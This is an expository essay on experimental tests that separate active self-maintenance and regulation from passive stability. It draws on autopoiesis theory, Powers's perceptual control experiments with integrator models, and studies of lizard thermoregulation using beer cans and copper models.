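# Tests that distinguish active self-maintenance from passive stability

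## What it means for a system to maintain itself

A rock, a candle flame and a bacterium can all last an hour, for different reasons. The rock lasts because nothing hits it hard enough to break it. The flame lasts because its heat keeps vaporising the wax it burns. The bacterium rebuilds its parts, pumps ions across its membrane and swims towards food. Active self-maintenance means that a system's own activity counteracts processes that would otherwise destroy its organisation, as in the bacterium. Passive stability means that a thing persists or returns to rest without such activity, like a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

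An observer who checked on a rock, a flame and a bacterium after an hour would find all three still there. Watching them more closely would not help much, because even things that move constantly, such as rivers, may not be maintaining themselves. *Living systems* opens with the remark that nobody says a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself. Ordinary speech therefore groups the flame with the rock, although it is thermodynamically closer to the bacterium. To find out which things act to maintain themselves, an experimenter has to interfere with them.

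### Two kinds of stability

The crudest way to interfere with a system is to seal it off from its surroundings. Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, uses the atom as his standard example of stability in an energy well, because it keeps its organisation until something strikes it with energy above a threshold. An isolated atom still exists after everything around it has settled to thermodynamic equilibrium (the state in which no net flows of heat or matter remain). Over an hour, the same is true of a rock. A flame exists only far from equilibrium, and it goes out when covered with a jar. A bacterium's metabolism also stops if the bacterium is sealed off, though this takes longer.

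Isolation separates the rock from the other two, but it cannot show what maintains them. Pumps and reservoirs can hold a vat of chemicals far from equilibrium, and the reactions in the vat will also run down once someone disconnects the pumps. Unlike the vat, the flame helps maintain the conditions it needs. It keeps the temperature above the combustion threshold, vaporises wax, and creates a convection current that brings in oxygen and removes waste. Bickhard calls this self-maintenance.

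A candle has no other process to switch to when its wax runs low, but a bacterium can switch. When it is swimming up a sugar gradient, swimming helps it, and it tends to continue. If it starts going down the gradient, where swimming harms it, it stops, tumbles and sets off again. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the system maintains its own property of being self-maintaining as its circumstances change.

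The line between self-maintenance and recursive self-maintenance is a little less sharp than the two examples suggest, because a flame also changes with conditions, leaning in a draught and shrinking as oxygen falls. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) restates recursive self-maintenance as a shift between qualitatively different processes. That presumably rules out leaning, though someone still has to decide what counts as qualitatively different. Bickhard counts a flame as self-maintaining, but the paper reserves active self-maintenance for systems with organisational closure, in which the constraints that channel energy through the system depend on one another for their existence. A cell's membrane, for example, confines the reactions that make more membrane. A flame builds neither its wick nor its candle, so on the paper's account it merely dissipates energy.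 Bickhard's usage seems more convenient for experimenters, since it lets them call a flame self-maintaining without implying that it can change course.

### Organisation, structure and autopoiesis

A bacterium replaces much of its material during its lifetime, so it persists without keeping the same molecules. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela accounted for this by distinguishing a system's organisation from its structure. Organisation is the set of relations among parts that must hold for the system to remain the kind of system it is. Structure is the actual parts and their current arrangement. A cell that replaces a damaged membrane lipid changes its structure but keeps its organisation. Grinding the cell up destroys its organisation, even though nearly all the molecules remain.

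Maturana and Varela coined the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for self and production, in 1972. It refers to a network of processes that produces its own components and boundary. The standard example is the living cell, whose reactions make the molecules of the membrane, while the membrane keeps the reactants close enough together to go on reacting. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than its own parts.

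The idea had predecessors. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, trace it through several earlier biologists, among them the embryologist Paul Weiss, who in 1969 wrote it as an inequality. A complex of parts is a system, on his definition, if

$V_S \ll V_A + V_B + \dots + V_n$

where $V_S$ is the variance of the features of the whole and the terms on the right are the variances of its constituents. In words, the parts fluctuate a great deal and the whole hardly at all. This sounds like a test, and it does pick up compensation among parts. But two connected tubes of water also pass it. The level in each tube rises and falls, the total volume stays constant, and nothing in the tubes is working to keep it so.

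### Homeostasis, essential variables, viability and precariousness

In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Claude Bernard described how an organism conserves its internal environment while its materials turn over. Homeostasis later became the name for keeping such internal conditions within a range. For example, when blood glucose rises after a meal, the pancreas releases insulin, tissues take up sugar, and the level comes back down. The British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby singled out essential variables, which must stay within limits if the organism is to survive. These include core body temperature but not hair length.

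Researchers dispute how far Ashby's scheme and autopoiesis amount to the same theory. In 2010, Tom Froese and John Stewart interpreted Maturana and Varela through Ashby, and Bich and Arnellos wrote their paper to contest that reading. They argue that Ashby describes changes in the states of fixed components, whereas autopoiesis concerns components that the system itself makes and breaks down. A temperature record can show that an essential variable stayed within its limits, but not whether the system produces the parts that kept it there. An experimenter would have to trace the system's materials to find that out.

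Viability is a stated measure of how well or how long a system continues to exist, such as the probability that a bacterium in a given sugar solution is alive a day later. It is a property of the whole system. Researchers can use it to check claims that a variable is essential, because pushing an essential variable out of range lowers viability.

A system is precarious if its organisation would disintegrate without its ongoing activity. An animal cell takes in water, swells and may burst if its ion pumps stop. *Irruption Theory* presents the version of this idea found in enactivism, the school of cognitive science that grew out of autopoiesis. In this version, a living thing's need to stay open to energy from outside is in tension with its need to stay distinct from its surroundings, because it would dissolve if it were completely open and starve if it were completely closed.

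Hinrichs and colleagues think a simulated system cannot be precarious, because an operator can suspend a simulation indefinitely and lose nothing. However, Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility and illustrate each with a simulated pattern.

### The Barandiaran criteria for agency

Some authors describe self-maintenance in terms of agency, although the usefulness of that term in biology is contested. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) counts a system as an agent if it meets three influential criteria: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

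A system has individuality if it separates itself from its surroundings, so that no observer has to define its boundary. A cell meets this condition, but a gas in a container does not, because the container holds the gas together. More precisely, the system must be a network in which every process depends on at least one other process and enables at least one other, and in which each process would tend to run down if cut off from the rest.

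Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of changes in how it and its environment affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues try two obvious ways of measuring this and find counterexamples to both. Energy spent will not do, because a gliding bird spends very little and lets the wind carry it, yet it steers. Statistical influence will not do either: a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it go through nearly the same descent. Their own proposal is weaker. System and environment constantly affect each other,

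$dS/dt = F_Q(S,E), \quad dE/dt = G_Q(S,E)$

where $S$ and $E$ are their states and $Q$ is the set of conditions on the interaction. During some interval $T$ the agent alters a subset $p$ of those conditions:

$\Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$

The diver's leg muscles change one constraint, the contact with solid ground, and gravity then pulls the diver down. The paper describes this account of asymmetry as still incomplete.

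Normativity means that the system makes these changes in relation to a norm, which it can meet or miss, and that the norm arises from what the system needs to keep going. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) contrasts agents with physics by saying that in agents, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. For example, a bacterium can fail to find sugar, but a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravitation.

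The borderline cases show why Barandiaran and colleagues require all three criteria. Parkinson's tremors are produced by a self-producing body, but they do not follow any norm of that body. A kitten warmed by its mother stays within viable temperature bounds, but the mother is regulating the temperature. A cell may benefit when osmosis evens out its sugar concentration, but its organisation does not cause the flow. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three criteria.

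Experiments can test asymmetry most directly, by removing the mother or stopping the bacterium's flagella and seeing whether the benefit disappears. They can test individuality in part, by cutting one process off from the others and seeing whether it runs down, but mapping the whole network takes detailed knowledge of the mechanism. Normativity is harder to test. Measurements can show that a change in behaviour is adaptive in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense, meaning that it helps to sustain the processes that make up the system. But researchers have to infer from how the system is built that the norm belongs to the system and not to the person who chose what to measure.

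They agree with an earlier argument that behaviour alone is weaker evidence for such features than study of the underlying organisation. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, accordingly classes their definition as architectural, meaning that it locates agency in internal organisation, whereas behavioural approaches judge by what an observer can see. Perturbation experiments fall between the two, since the experimenter often intervenes in the mechanism but measures the result in behaviour.

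### Why autopoiesis produced few hypotheses

Fifty years of theory about autopoiesis have led to fewer experiments than one might expect. In *From autopoiesis to self-optimization* (2023), Froese, Weber and colleagues argue that autopoiesis failed to connect productively with mainstream biology partly for theoretical reasons, but mainly because researchers found it hard to derive specific working hypotheses from it.

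Autopoiesis is hard to test partly because of how it is defined. Every living cell is autopoietic by definition, so no observation of a living cell could count against the theory. A system either meets the definition or does not, so the definition can't be used to predict how fast a cell declines after losing a given pump, or which of two cells will outlive the other. Instruments measure a system's parts rather than its organisation, and on this theory the parts may change while the organisation stays the same. Bich and Arnellos, who defend autopoiesis, acknowledge that it is too abstract and that it leaves adaptive interaction, thermodynamics and the instability of living systems underdeveloped.

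Froese and colleagues describe a way out that enactive researchers have already begun to take, which is to unpack autopoiesis into concepts that are easier to measure: precariousness, adaptivity and agency. Adaptivity shows what the gain might be. Di Paolo gave an adaptive action a time course in 2005: the system senses a harmful tendency, activates a response, reverses the tendency and switches the response off. A ball in a bowl has no such sequence. The force on it acts from the instant of displacement, and nothing switches on or off. (A delay alone would prove little, since heat also takes time to pass through a thick wall.)

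Others have tried to quantify closure. Hinrichs and colleagues propose a measure that is mainly the ratio of how well the system's own past predicts its future to how well the state of its surroundings predicts it. A rock would score well on that ratio, so they add a factor that pushes the score towards zero for isolated systems that merely conserve their initial state. However, a large rock that exchanges heat with the air is not isolated and might still score well. A separate requirement, a sustained throughput of free energy, excludes it.

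### Stable, regulated, self-sustaining

Most experimenters work with weaker claims than autopoiesis. Three of these are easy to confuse: that a variable is stable, that something regulates it, and that the regulation keeps the regulator in existence. A deep cellar's temperature is stable all year without regulation, because the surrounding earth warms and cools slowly. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a living room by running the heating longer on colder nights, but it would remain intact in a cold room. A mammal regulates its core temperature, and if it stops doing so for long enough, the whole animal dies, including the brain and muscles that did the regulating.

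Autopoiesis requires more than regulation that keeps the regulator in existence, because an autopoietic system must also produce its own components. Suppose a thermostat controls the heating in a mountain hut, and a hard frost would crack its circuit. The thermostat keeps itself in existence by regulating the temperature, but it makes none of its own components. A flame, by contrast, sustains itself without regulating anything in particular.

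It also matters which system is supposed to benefit. Barandiaran and colleagues allow networks of habits, as well as metabolisms, to count as autonomous. A smoker's habit, for example, may sustain itself effectively while shortening the smoker's life. An experimenter who measures only the smoker's survival will miss the habit's self-maintenance.

Three kinds of test bear on these claims. In a recovery test, the experimenter disturbs the system and measures whether it recovers, how fast, and by what means. In a restricted-action test, the experimenter blocks or limits the system's actions, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures whether the system degrades. In an anticipation test, the experimenter checks whether the system changes before a disturbance in a way that reduces the resulting harm.

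A recovery test means little without a passive baseline, which is a measurement or calculation of what the same variable would have done if the system had done nothing. A ball in a bowl, for example, rolls back to the bottom after every push without doing anything. Restricting what the system can do comes closer to testing whether the regulator maintains itself, provided that the regulator degrades and not just the variable it was controlling. If a thermostat is switched off, the room gets cold but the thermostat is undamaged.

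## How people hold a cursor steady, and the test for a controlled variable

A driver in a gusty crosswind keeps turning the wheel one way and then the other to hold the car in its lane, so the wind shows in the driver's hand movements and hardly at all in the car's path. William T. Powers (1926–2013), the American founder of perceptual control theory, built a general test for regulation on observations like this. His theory holds that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to a preferred state. He calls this control, and he calls the preferred state the reference level.

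In *DEMO1*, a manual for a set of computer demonstrations, Powers (1990) distinguishes a disturbance from its effect. If someone wired the branches of a tree in place, the wind would push on them as hard as before, but they would hardly move. A person with a wind gauge could work out that something was pushing back. But wires are a passive support, so finding that a disturbance has little effect is only the first step in a test for regulation.

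### The test, step by step

Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, explained the test to readers of the computer magazine *Byte*, using a life-sized statue as his example. The experimenter starts by guessing at a variable that might be controlled, such as the statue's tilt. It has to be a variable rather than a thing. On Powers's account, a driver can control a car's speed, direction or distance from the car in front, but not the car itself.

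The experimenter then uses mechanics to calculate how far each push should tilt the statue if nothing pushes back, and pushes it from different sides and with different strengths. If the statue tilts about as far as predicted, the test ends without finding a control system. If it tilts much less, something is opposing the push. Powers (1995), in *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial*, asks for an actual effect at least an order of magnitude smaller than the predicted one.

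The experimenter next looks for whatever is opposing the push. If an iron rod runs up the statue's back, the experimenter left its stiffness out of the calculation, and a corrected prediction will match what happened. But suppose the base tilts west whenever someone pushes the statue east, always by just enough to cancel the push. This opposition varies systematically with the disturbance. The experimenter follows the wires from the motors in the base and finds a black box a few yards away.

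The last step is to find what the box senses and block it. In Powers's example, the experimenter first covers a photocell near the statue. Some floodlights come on, but the statue resists as firmly as before, so the photocell was there to control the lights. Four strain gauges in the base register where the statue's weight rests, and when the experimenter disconnects them, a push tilts the statue. The box was therefore controlling the position of the weight on the base, and the visible tilt was only related to that.

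Cutting the wires to the motors would also have made the statue easy to tilt. That would have shown that the motors resisted the tilt, but not which variable the box was controlling. Blocking the sensor while the motors still have power shows both.

Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, describes the test as roughly the inverse of an ordinary psychology experiment, since the experimenter looks for a disturbance that has no effect. A disturbance can easily seem to have no effect because it was too weak or the instrument was too coarse. Experimenters guard against this by comparing the result with the calculated effect, which is a passive baseline in the sense used above. They can use mechanics to calculate the baseline for a statue. The calculation is harder for an animal warming in the sun, but researchers can instead measure the baseline with physical models of the animal.

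### Powers's tracking experiments

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, applied the method to people. A practised subject sat in front of a screen and held a control stick that pivoted near the elbow. On the screen a short bar of light, the cursor, could move up and down over a fixed grid of dots. Sixty times a second, the computer set the cursor's position to the sum of two numbers:

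$c = h + d$

where $h$ is the position of the handle and $d$ is a disturbance. The computer made the disturbance by smoothing random numbers until they varied no faster than about 0.2 cycles per second. The subject could not see $d$ or sense it in any way except through the cursor. Each run lasted about a minute. Before it began, the computer held $d$ at zero while Powers recorded where the subject chose to keep the cursor.

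In the simplest version, Powers asked the subject to keep the cursor level with the middle row of dots. The cursor strayed from that row by about 2% of full scale (root mean square, a kind of average deviation), while the handle moved in a near mirror image of the disturbance. Powers then asked for "some other position" and got the same results around the new level. The apparatus had not changed, so the subject must have been setting the reference level.

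The preferred state can be a pattern of movement rather than a fixed position. Powers also asked subjects to move the cursor in a slow rhythm they chose themselves. With no disturbance, the handle and cursor moved together. Once the disturbance started, the cursor kept its rhythm while the handle made large, irregular movements. Powers judged these traces by eye, which he considered adequate for a demonstration but not for serious work.

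In another experiment, Powers put a cubic function between the handle and the cursor, so that a given movement of the handle had up to three times as much effect at the edges of the screen as in the middle. Most subjects noticed nothing, and the cursor still strayed by about 2%. But a plot of handle position against disturbance now followed the inverse of the cubic. A psychologist who didn't know about the cubic function might mistake the shape of that plot for a fact about the person, although it came entirely from the apparatus. In a harder version, the handle worked backwards near the middle of the screen. A few subjects complained that it was broken, then learned to jump across that region and did as well as before.

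To show how an observer could find the controlled variable without being told, Powers put four cursors on the screen, each with its own disturbance. One handle moved all four, two of them upwards and two downwards. The subject picked one cursor and held it still. Everything the subject did affected all four, so the handle movements alone could not reveal the choice. Powers compared each cursor's observed variance, $V_{obs}$, with an expected variance, $V_{exp}$, in a stability factor:

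$S = 1 - \sqrt{V_{exp}/V_{obs}}$

The expected variance is the sum of the variances that the handle and the disturbance would contribute if they moved independently. $S$ is zero if the cursor varies as much as expected, negative if the subject's actions stabilise it, and positive if they make it less stable. For a controlled cursor, Powers usually found values between −4 and −9. For the other cursors, $S$ ranged from −1 to +1 in short runs and came close to 0 in runs of ten minutes. The disturbance is so slow that it makes only about a dozen full swings in a minute, so chance can easily move $S$ away from 0 in a short run.

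Suppose the handle and the disturbance each have a variance of 1. If they were independent, the cursor's variance would be 2. With a correlation of −0.99, it is $1 + 1 - 2(0.99) = 0.02$, a hundred times smaller, and $S = 1 - 10 = -9$. An $S$ of −4 corresponds to a correlation of −0.96, a little weaker than the magnitude of 0.99 that Powers gives as normal.

This baseline describes a subject who moves the handle just as much but without regard to the disturbance, rather than one who does nothing. If the handle were at rest, the cursor's variance in the example would be 1 instead of 2, and the same performance would score about −6. The difference hardly matters here, but it would matter for a system whose movements are large and only slightly helpful, which could score well against independent movement and still do worse than if it had stayed still.

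Powers completed the test by covering cursors with a strip of cardboard. The subject lost control when he covered the controlled cursor, but not when he covered any of the others. He also asked subjects to hold constant some aspect of the display other than a single cursor's position. Most were baffled at first, but they eventually found that they could keep two cursors level with each other, or three in a straight line. He counted 16 aspects of the display that a person could hold constant with one handle, though only one at a time. When a subject keeps two cursors level, both still wander, so an observer who tested them separately would probably miss the control.

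### A passive system and a regulated one

Two small equations show why Powers relied on continuing disturbances and did not simply knock the cursor and watch it return. Let $x$ be how far a variable is from its undisturbed value. In a passive system,

$x' = -kx + d$

where $x'$ is the rate of change of $x$, $d$ is the disturbance, and $k$ is the strength of whatever physical tendency pulls $x$ back to zero. A cup of tea that cools towards room temperature behaves roughly like this. The regulated system has the same tendency and also an action, $u$:

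$x' = -kx + u + d, \quad u' = -gx$

The action keeps changing while $x$ is not zero, and it changes faster the larger $x$ is. In effect, $u$ adds up past errors, so engineers call this kind of component an integrator. Powers's data suggested that his subjects moved the handle in roughly this way. For example, $k$ could be $0.5$ and $g$ could be $0.25$.

Suppose that a brief push moves $x$ to 1 and then stops. In the passive system, $x$ decays smoothly and has fallen to 0.14 after four time units. In the regulated system it crosses zero, reaches about −0.3 on the other side, and then settles at zero. Both systems recover, and the passive one looks rather better at it. The overshoot is not a sign of regulation, because once the push is over the regulated system obeys

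$x'' + 0.5x' + 0.25x = 0$

which is also the equation of a weight on a damped spring.

A constant disturbance, such as $d = 1$, does separate them. The passive system comes to rest where the pull back equals the disturbance, so $0.5x = 1$ and $x = 2$. The regulated system cannot come to rest while $x$ differs from zero, because $u$ would still be changing. It settles at $x = 0$, where the action $u = -1$ exactly cancels the disturbance.

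Under a slow ramp, $d = 0.05t$, the passive system's error grows by 0.1 per unit time. In the regulated system, the action has to change as fast as the disturbance but in the opposite direction, so $u' = -0.05$. Since $u' = -0.25x$, the error settles at $x = 0.2$. It doesn't reach zero because a single integrator's output changes only while there is some error. The action follows the disturbance about two time units late.

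### Freezing the action and removing it

A restricted-action test on the regulated system could take two forms, which give different results. Both start from the settled state, where $d = 1$, $u = -1$ and $x = 0$. If the experimenter removes the action, so that $u = 0$, then $x$ climbs towards 2, as in the passive system. If the experimenter instead freezes the action at −1, it still cancels the disturbance, and $x$ stays at zero for as long as $d$ stays at 1.

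Freezing the action has no visible effect until the disturbance changes. If $d$ rises to 1.5, $x$ moves to 1. If the disturbance stops, $x$ goes to −2, because it no longer opposes the frozen action. In Powers's experiment, locking the handle would freeze the action, and unplugging it would remove the action. A subject with a locked handle might appear to have perfect control for a second or two, until the disturbance drifted.

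An experimenter who only removes the action can mistake steady support for regulation. A heater that runs at the same power all winter may keep a shed's pipes from bursting, and switching it off on a cold night will do damage. But the heater does not respond to the cold, so holding its output constant would change nothing. Removing the activity shows only that it matters. To show that its variation with the disturbance also matters, the experimenter has to hold the activity constant and then change the disturbance.

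### Stiff systems and second integrators

A stiff passive system can be mistaken for a regulated one. With $k = 50$ and no action, a constant disturbance of 1 moves $x$ by only 0.02. Under the ramp, the error grows by 0.001 per unit time, so it takes about 200 time units to reach the 0.2 at which the regulated system settled. Over any shorter run, the stiff system does better. An experimenter who believed that $k$ was 0.5 would expect movements a hundred times larger than those observed. For a slowly varying disturbance, this gives an $S$ of about −99, far more negative than any value Powers found in people.

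The correct value of $k$ would bring $S$ back to zero, so in principle a good baseline is enough. In practice the experimenter often cannot measure $k$ separately from the system's activity. Consider a regulator whose action is simply proportional to the present error, $u = -49.5x$, in a system with $k = 0.5$. Its equation is

$x' = -0.5x - 49.5x + d = -50x + d$

which is the equation of the stiff passive system. No record of $x$, however precise and under whatever disturbance, could tell the two apart. The experimenter has to look for the means of opposition and interfere with it, as Powers does when he follows the wires and disconnects the strain gauges. Stiffness has no sensor to disconnect.

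The ramp can mislead in another way. An experimenter who sees a system keep up with a steadily growing disturbance, with no error at all, may suspect that it is predicting the disturbance. A second integrator is enough to produce this. Let $w$ add up the error over time, and let the action respond to $w$ as well:

$u' = -0.25x - 0.05w, \quad w' = x$

When the ramp begins, the error rises to about 0.18 after about five time units and then decays to zero. By then $w$ has reached 1, so the term $0.05w$ equals the slope of the ramp, and the action keeps pace with the disturbance without further error to drive it.

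Control engineers explain this by the internal model principle. Roughly, to cancel a lasting disturbance completely, even when its other parameters are slightly off, a stable linear feedback loop must contain a mechanism that can generate the same kind of signal by itself. An integrator with no input holds its output constant, so one integrator can cancel a constant disturbance. Two in a row can generate a ramp. To cancel a sine wave, the loop needs an oscillator of the same frequency.

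Calling this a "model" slightly overstates it, because in the example it is only one stored number, which the system acquired by making errors after the ramp had started. That number contains no information about when a ramp will begin or end. When the ramp stops, the action keeps growing for a while, and an error of about 0.18 appears in the opposite direction.

A small error during a ramp therefore does not show anticipation. To show it, the experimenter needs a signal that comes before the disturbance, and must check whether the system acts on that signal before $x$ has moved. Engineers call a related arrangement feedforward. The teaching page *Feedforward Control* describes a sensor that measures the disturbance as it enters the process and a controller that adjusts its action to cancel it. Powers gives the example of a thermometer outside the house that turns on the furnace when the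 weather suddenly gets colder, before the rooms have cooled. Packing that thermometer in ice would start the furnace on a warm day. Such a false cue would have no effect on the loop with two integrators. Experiments on microbes also use advance cues to test for anticipation.

Powers thought little of feedforward as an account of behaviour. In one of his demonstrations, people see the disturbance on the screen but not the cursor, and have to move the handle by an equal and opposite amount. With practice they do fairly well, but never as well as when they can see the cursor, and they can only calibrate their movements by looking at the results between runs. His argument shows that someone has to tune a feedforward system by its effects. But that tuning could have happened long before the experiment, and the system would still be acting ahead of the disturbance.

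The four versions of the model compare as follows.

| System | After a brief push | Constant disturbance, d = 1 | Slow ramp, d = 0.05t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, k = 0.5 | Returns to 0 | Settles at 2 | Error grows by 0.1 per unit time |
| Regulated, one integrator | Returns to 0 after overshooting | Settles at 0 | Error settles at 0.2 |
| Stiff passive, k = 50 | Returns to 0 almost at once | Settles at 0.02 | Error grows by 0.001 per unit time |
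| Regulated, two integrators | Returns to 0 after overshooting | Settles at 0 | Error peaks near 0.18, then falls to 0 |

### Objections to the method

Some psychologists resisted Powers because they thought engineering models had already had their chance. Alphonse Chapanis, president of the Society of Engineering Psychologists in 1960, called the servomechanism a greatly oversimplified description of a restricted part of human behaviour, and regarded such models as mere analogies. Powers replied that servomechanisms were modelled on people. Engineers designed them to take over jobs that people had been doing, such as adjusting a valve to keep a meter reading steady, and had to study what the person did before they could build the machine. This explains why control theory fits people doing that kind of job, but it doesn't settle whether the theory fits the rest of behaviour.

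A more specific complaint was that subjects might have memorised the disturbance, which was a sine wave in Powers's early experiments. He thought this absurd, since subjects could not see the disturbance, but he switched to a random-number routine that would take 37,000 hours to repeat. Subjects held the cursor just as well. The change was worth making, because a person could learn the rhythm of a sine wave from the movements needed to cancel it, and the internal model principle shows how this would help them keep the cursor steady.

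In Powers's experiments, the correlation between the controlled cursor and the handle was usually below 0.1, although the subject could see the cursor. The correlation between the handle and the disturbance, which the subject could not see, was above 0.99 in magnitude. Powers concluded that the model of behaviour as a response to a stimulus had broken down, along with the basis of experimental psychology. Marken later obtained similar figures from a participant who kept a cursor within about 1% of its possible range. In a linear regression, cursor position explained only 5% of the variance in mouse position.

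These figures are weaker evidence against cause and effect than Powers suggested. In the regulated model, the error during a ramp settles at a constant 0.2 while the action keeps growing, so their correlation is zero even though only the error drives the action. A low correlation at a given instant is expected if the handle responds to accumulated past errors, and a more elaborate causal model could allow for that. The figures do show that an experimenter who simply correlates stimuli with responses will pick the wrong variable.

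Powers had better evidence against a one-way chain from stimulus to response. In *DEMO1*, the user can change how much the handle affects the cursor. When the effect is doubled, people move the handle half as far and the cursor stays where it was. If the disturbance caused a fixed set of hand movements, the cursor would swing wildly. A one-way account could explain this result only by adding that people adjust their movements according to the result, which reintroduces feedback.

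Marken says the 1978 paper had very little impact on experimental psychology. He suggests that it seemed irrelevant because, in a typical experiment, the subject's response has no obvious effect on the stimulus. He argues that the feedback loop is there but experimenters overlook it because they do not ask what the subject is trying to achieve. That is plausible for some tasks, but someone would have to identify the controlled variable in each of them. Powers's evidence is fairly thin by ordinary standards, since he describes typical results from practised subjects and gives no figures for how much people differed. This probably does not matter for demonstrating that people can regulate a cursor, because the effect is very large and anyone with a joystick can repeat it.

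The test also has limits that its supporters accept. It can rule out control of a particular variable, but as Marken points out, it cannot show that an organism is controlling nothing, because there is always another variable to try. It does not give a sharp boundary either. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, cases of control differ only in the size of the relevant quantities. Powers's order-of-magnitude threshold is a convention, and a weak regulator that halved the effect of every disturbance would fail the test.

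The sensor-blocking step can also mislead when an organism has several ways of sensing the same thing. Powers's rule is that if control survives when the experimenter blocks a sensor, it was not the right sensor. But a person who loses sight of a handrail can go on holding it by touch. An experimenter who blocked sight and touch one at a time would see control survive both times and wrongly conclude that neither sense was involved. Blocking the senses in combination solves this, as long as the experimenter knows what the alternatives are.

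### The thermostat

A living-room thermostat passes every step of the test, with air temperature as the variable. The experimenter opens a window on a cold day and calculates from the heat loss that the room should cool by ten degrees, but it cools by half a degree. The furnace is running for longer than before. When the experimenter covers the thermostat with a warm cloth, the furnace stops and the room gets cold.

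Supporters of perceptual control theory would not object to grouping thermostats with organisms. Marken introduces the thermostat on the first page of *The Study of Living Control Systems* as a nonliving control system, and he treats organisms as equivalent to such systems in that both reach their goals despite disturbances. He takes his standard of purpose from William James, who compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. A card placed in front of the magnet stops the filings, whereas Romeo climbs the wall to reach Juliet. Like Romeo, a thermostat reaches a fixed end by varying what it does, though it can vary only how long the furnace runs.

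The test is thus a test for regulation and was never meant to detect self-maintenance. The cursor experiments make the same point, since the people in them were certainly alive, but nothing about their survival depended on a bar of light. Choosing a more vital variable does not help by itself. Powers also analysed animals that press a lever $n$ times for each pellet of food. If the animal controls its rate of feeding, and the experimenter drops extra pellets into the dish, it should press at the rate

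$\text{presses} = n \times (\text{preferred rate of feeding} - \text{rate of free food})$

and stop when the free food alone reaches the preferred rate. Powers says that this agrees with observation. The animal will starve without food, but the pressing rate does not reveal that. A machine with a pellet counter could follow the same formula.

What the thermostat lacks is easy to state in the model. The number $g$, which measures how strongly the system responds to error, is fixed. It stays at 0.25 however far $x$ strays and however long it stays there. In a system that maintained itself, the machinery behind $g$ would wear out and the system would have to rebuild it, which it could do only while $x$ was within a viable range. For example:

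$g' = 0.025 - 0.1g$ while $x$ is between −1 and 1

$g' = -0.1g$ otherwise

As long as $x$ stays in range, $g$ holds steady at 0.25 and the system behaves exactly like the regulated one above, so Powers's test could not distinguish the two. If the experimenter sets $d = 1$, lets the system settle, and then blocks its action, $x$ soon leaves the viable range and $g$ begins to fall. If the experimenter restores the action after 5 time units, the system brings $x$ back and then rebuilds $g$. After 30 time units of blocking, $g$ has fallen to about 0.014, and the action is too weak to return $x$ to the viable range. With a fixed $g$, control would return fully after any delay.

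The experimenter therefore also needs to observe the regulator during and after a period in which it cannot regulate. A cold week without regulation would harm a mammal but leave a thermostat intact. Blocking may also harm a regulator directly, for instance if the experimenter uses a poison. To check for this, the experimenter can block the action and keep $x$ in range by other means. An anaesthetised mouse regulates its temperature poorly. It usually recovers if it lies on a heated pad, but with the same dose on a cold bench it may die.

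## Lizards compared with objects that cannot act

A lizard takes nearly all of its heat from its surroundings, unlike a mouse, which produces most of its own. It therefore controls its temperature mainly by moving between sun and shade and by changing its posture, which makes regulation hard for an observer to recognise. Suppose a researcher catches fifty lizards in a forest and all of them are close to 28 °C. They may be choosing where to sit based on temperature, but if every branch and patch of ground is also close to 28 °C, lizards that paid no attention to temperature would give the same readings.

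Early field biologists measured air temperature as well as lizards' body temperatures. Vickers and Schwarzkopf (2016), in *A Random Walk in the Park*, trace this practice to a 1944 study of desert reptiles by Cowles and Bogert. If the two temperatures differed, biologists attributed the difference to the lizard's behaviour.

### Heath's beer cans

Biologists had judged whether lizards regulate their temperature by comparing it with the temperature of the air. In 1964, James Heath showed in *Science* that a beer can could pass this test. According to Anole Annals' *How Beer Advanced Anole Thermal Biology* (2011), he filled thirteen cans with tap water and put eleven in the sun and two in the shade. A can in the sun absorbs radiation and becomes warmer than the air. Because water heats and cools slowly, the can also stays warm for a while when a cloud passes.

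Heath's cans showed that a gap between body and air temperature, however large, was no evidence for or against a lizard actively regulating its temperature. A lizard at 35 °C on a 25 °C morning might have chosen its rock for the warmth, or it might have stopped there to look for ants. To tell which, biologists needed to know what temperature the lizard would have had in the other places it could have stopped.

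### Copper models and the preferred range

The operative temperature of a spot is the temperature an animal would settle at if it stayed there and did nothing to warm or cool itself. Biologists usually measure it with a thermometer inside a hollow copper model of the animal. The model has the animal's size and shape and is painted to reflect about as much sunlight as the animal's skin. It responds to sun, wind and warm ground much as the animal's body would, so biologists don't have to calculate these effects separately. Models scattered at random measure the temperatures available to an animal that does not choose where to go.

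Hertz (1992), in *Evaluating thermal resource partitioning by sympatric lizards Anolis cooki and A. cristatellus*, used such models to study two species of anole, a group of mostly small, tree-climbing lizards, in a desert scrub forest in Puerto Rico. *A. cristatellus* was on average 2 to 3 °C cooler than the randomly placed models and was almost inactive during the warm middle of the day. Both species basked at rates that random positioning did not predict.

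This evidence is much better than a comparison with the air, but it applies to one population in one place. Huey (1974), in *Behavioral thermoregulation in lizards*, found that *A. cristatellus* regulated its temperature in an open habitat. In the adjacent forest, where basking sites were few and far apart, the same species tolerated lower and more variable temperatures.

The models also can't show which temperature a lizard is aiming at. To find that, biologists put the animal in a laboratory enclosure that is hot at one end and cool at the other, and record the temperatures it chooses. Vickers and Schwarzkopf used a two-metre aluminium slab that ran from 20 °C to 45 °C. They let each rainbow skink (a small Australian lizard) get used to the slab for 40 minutes, then took its temperature ten times, once every 20 minutes. They used the middle half of the readings, from 31.4 to 33.8 °C, as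 the preferred range for that species. This range corresponds to the reference level in the cursor experiments, and the models provide the equivalent of the calculated effect of the disturbance.

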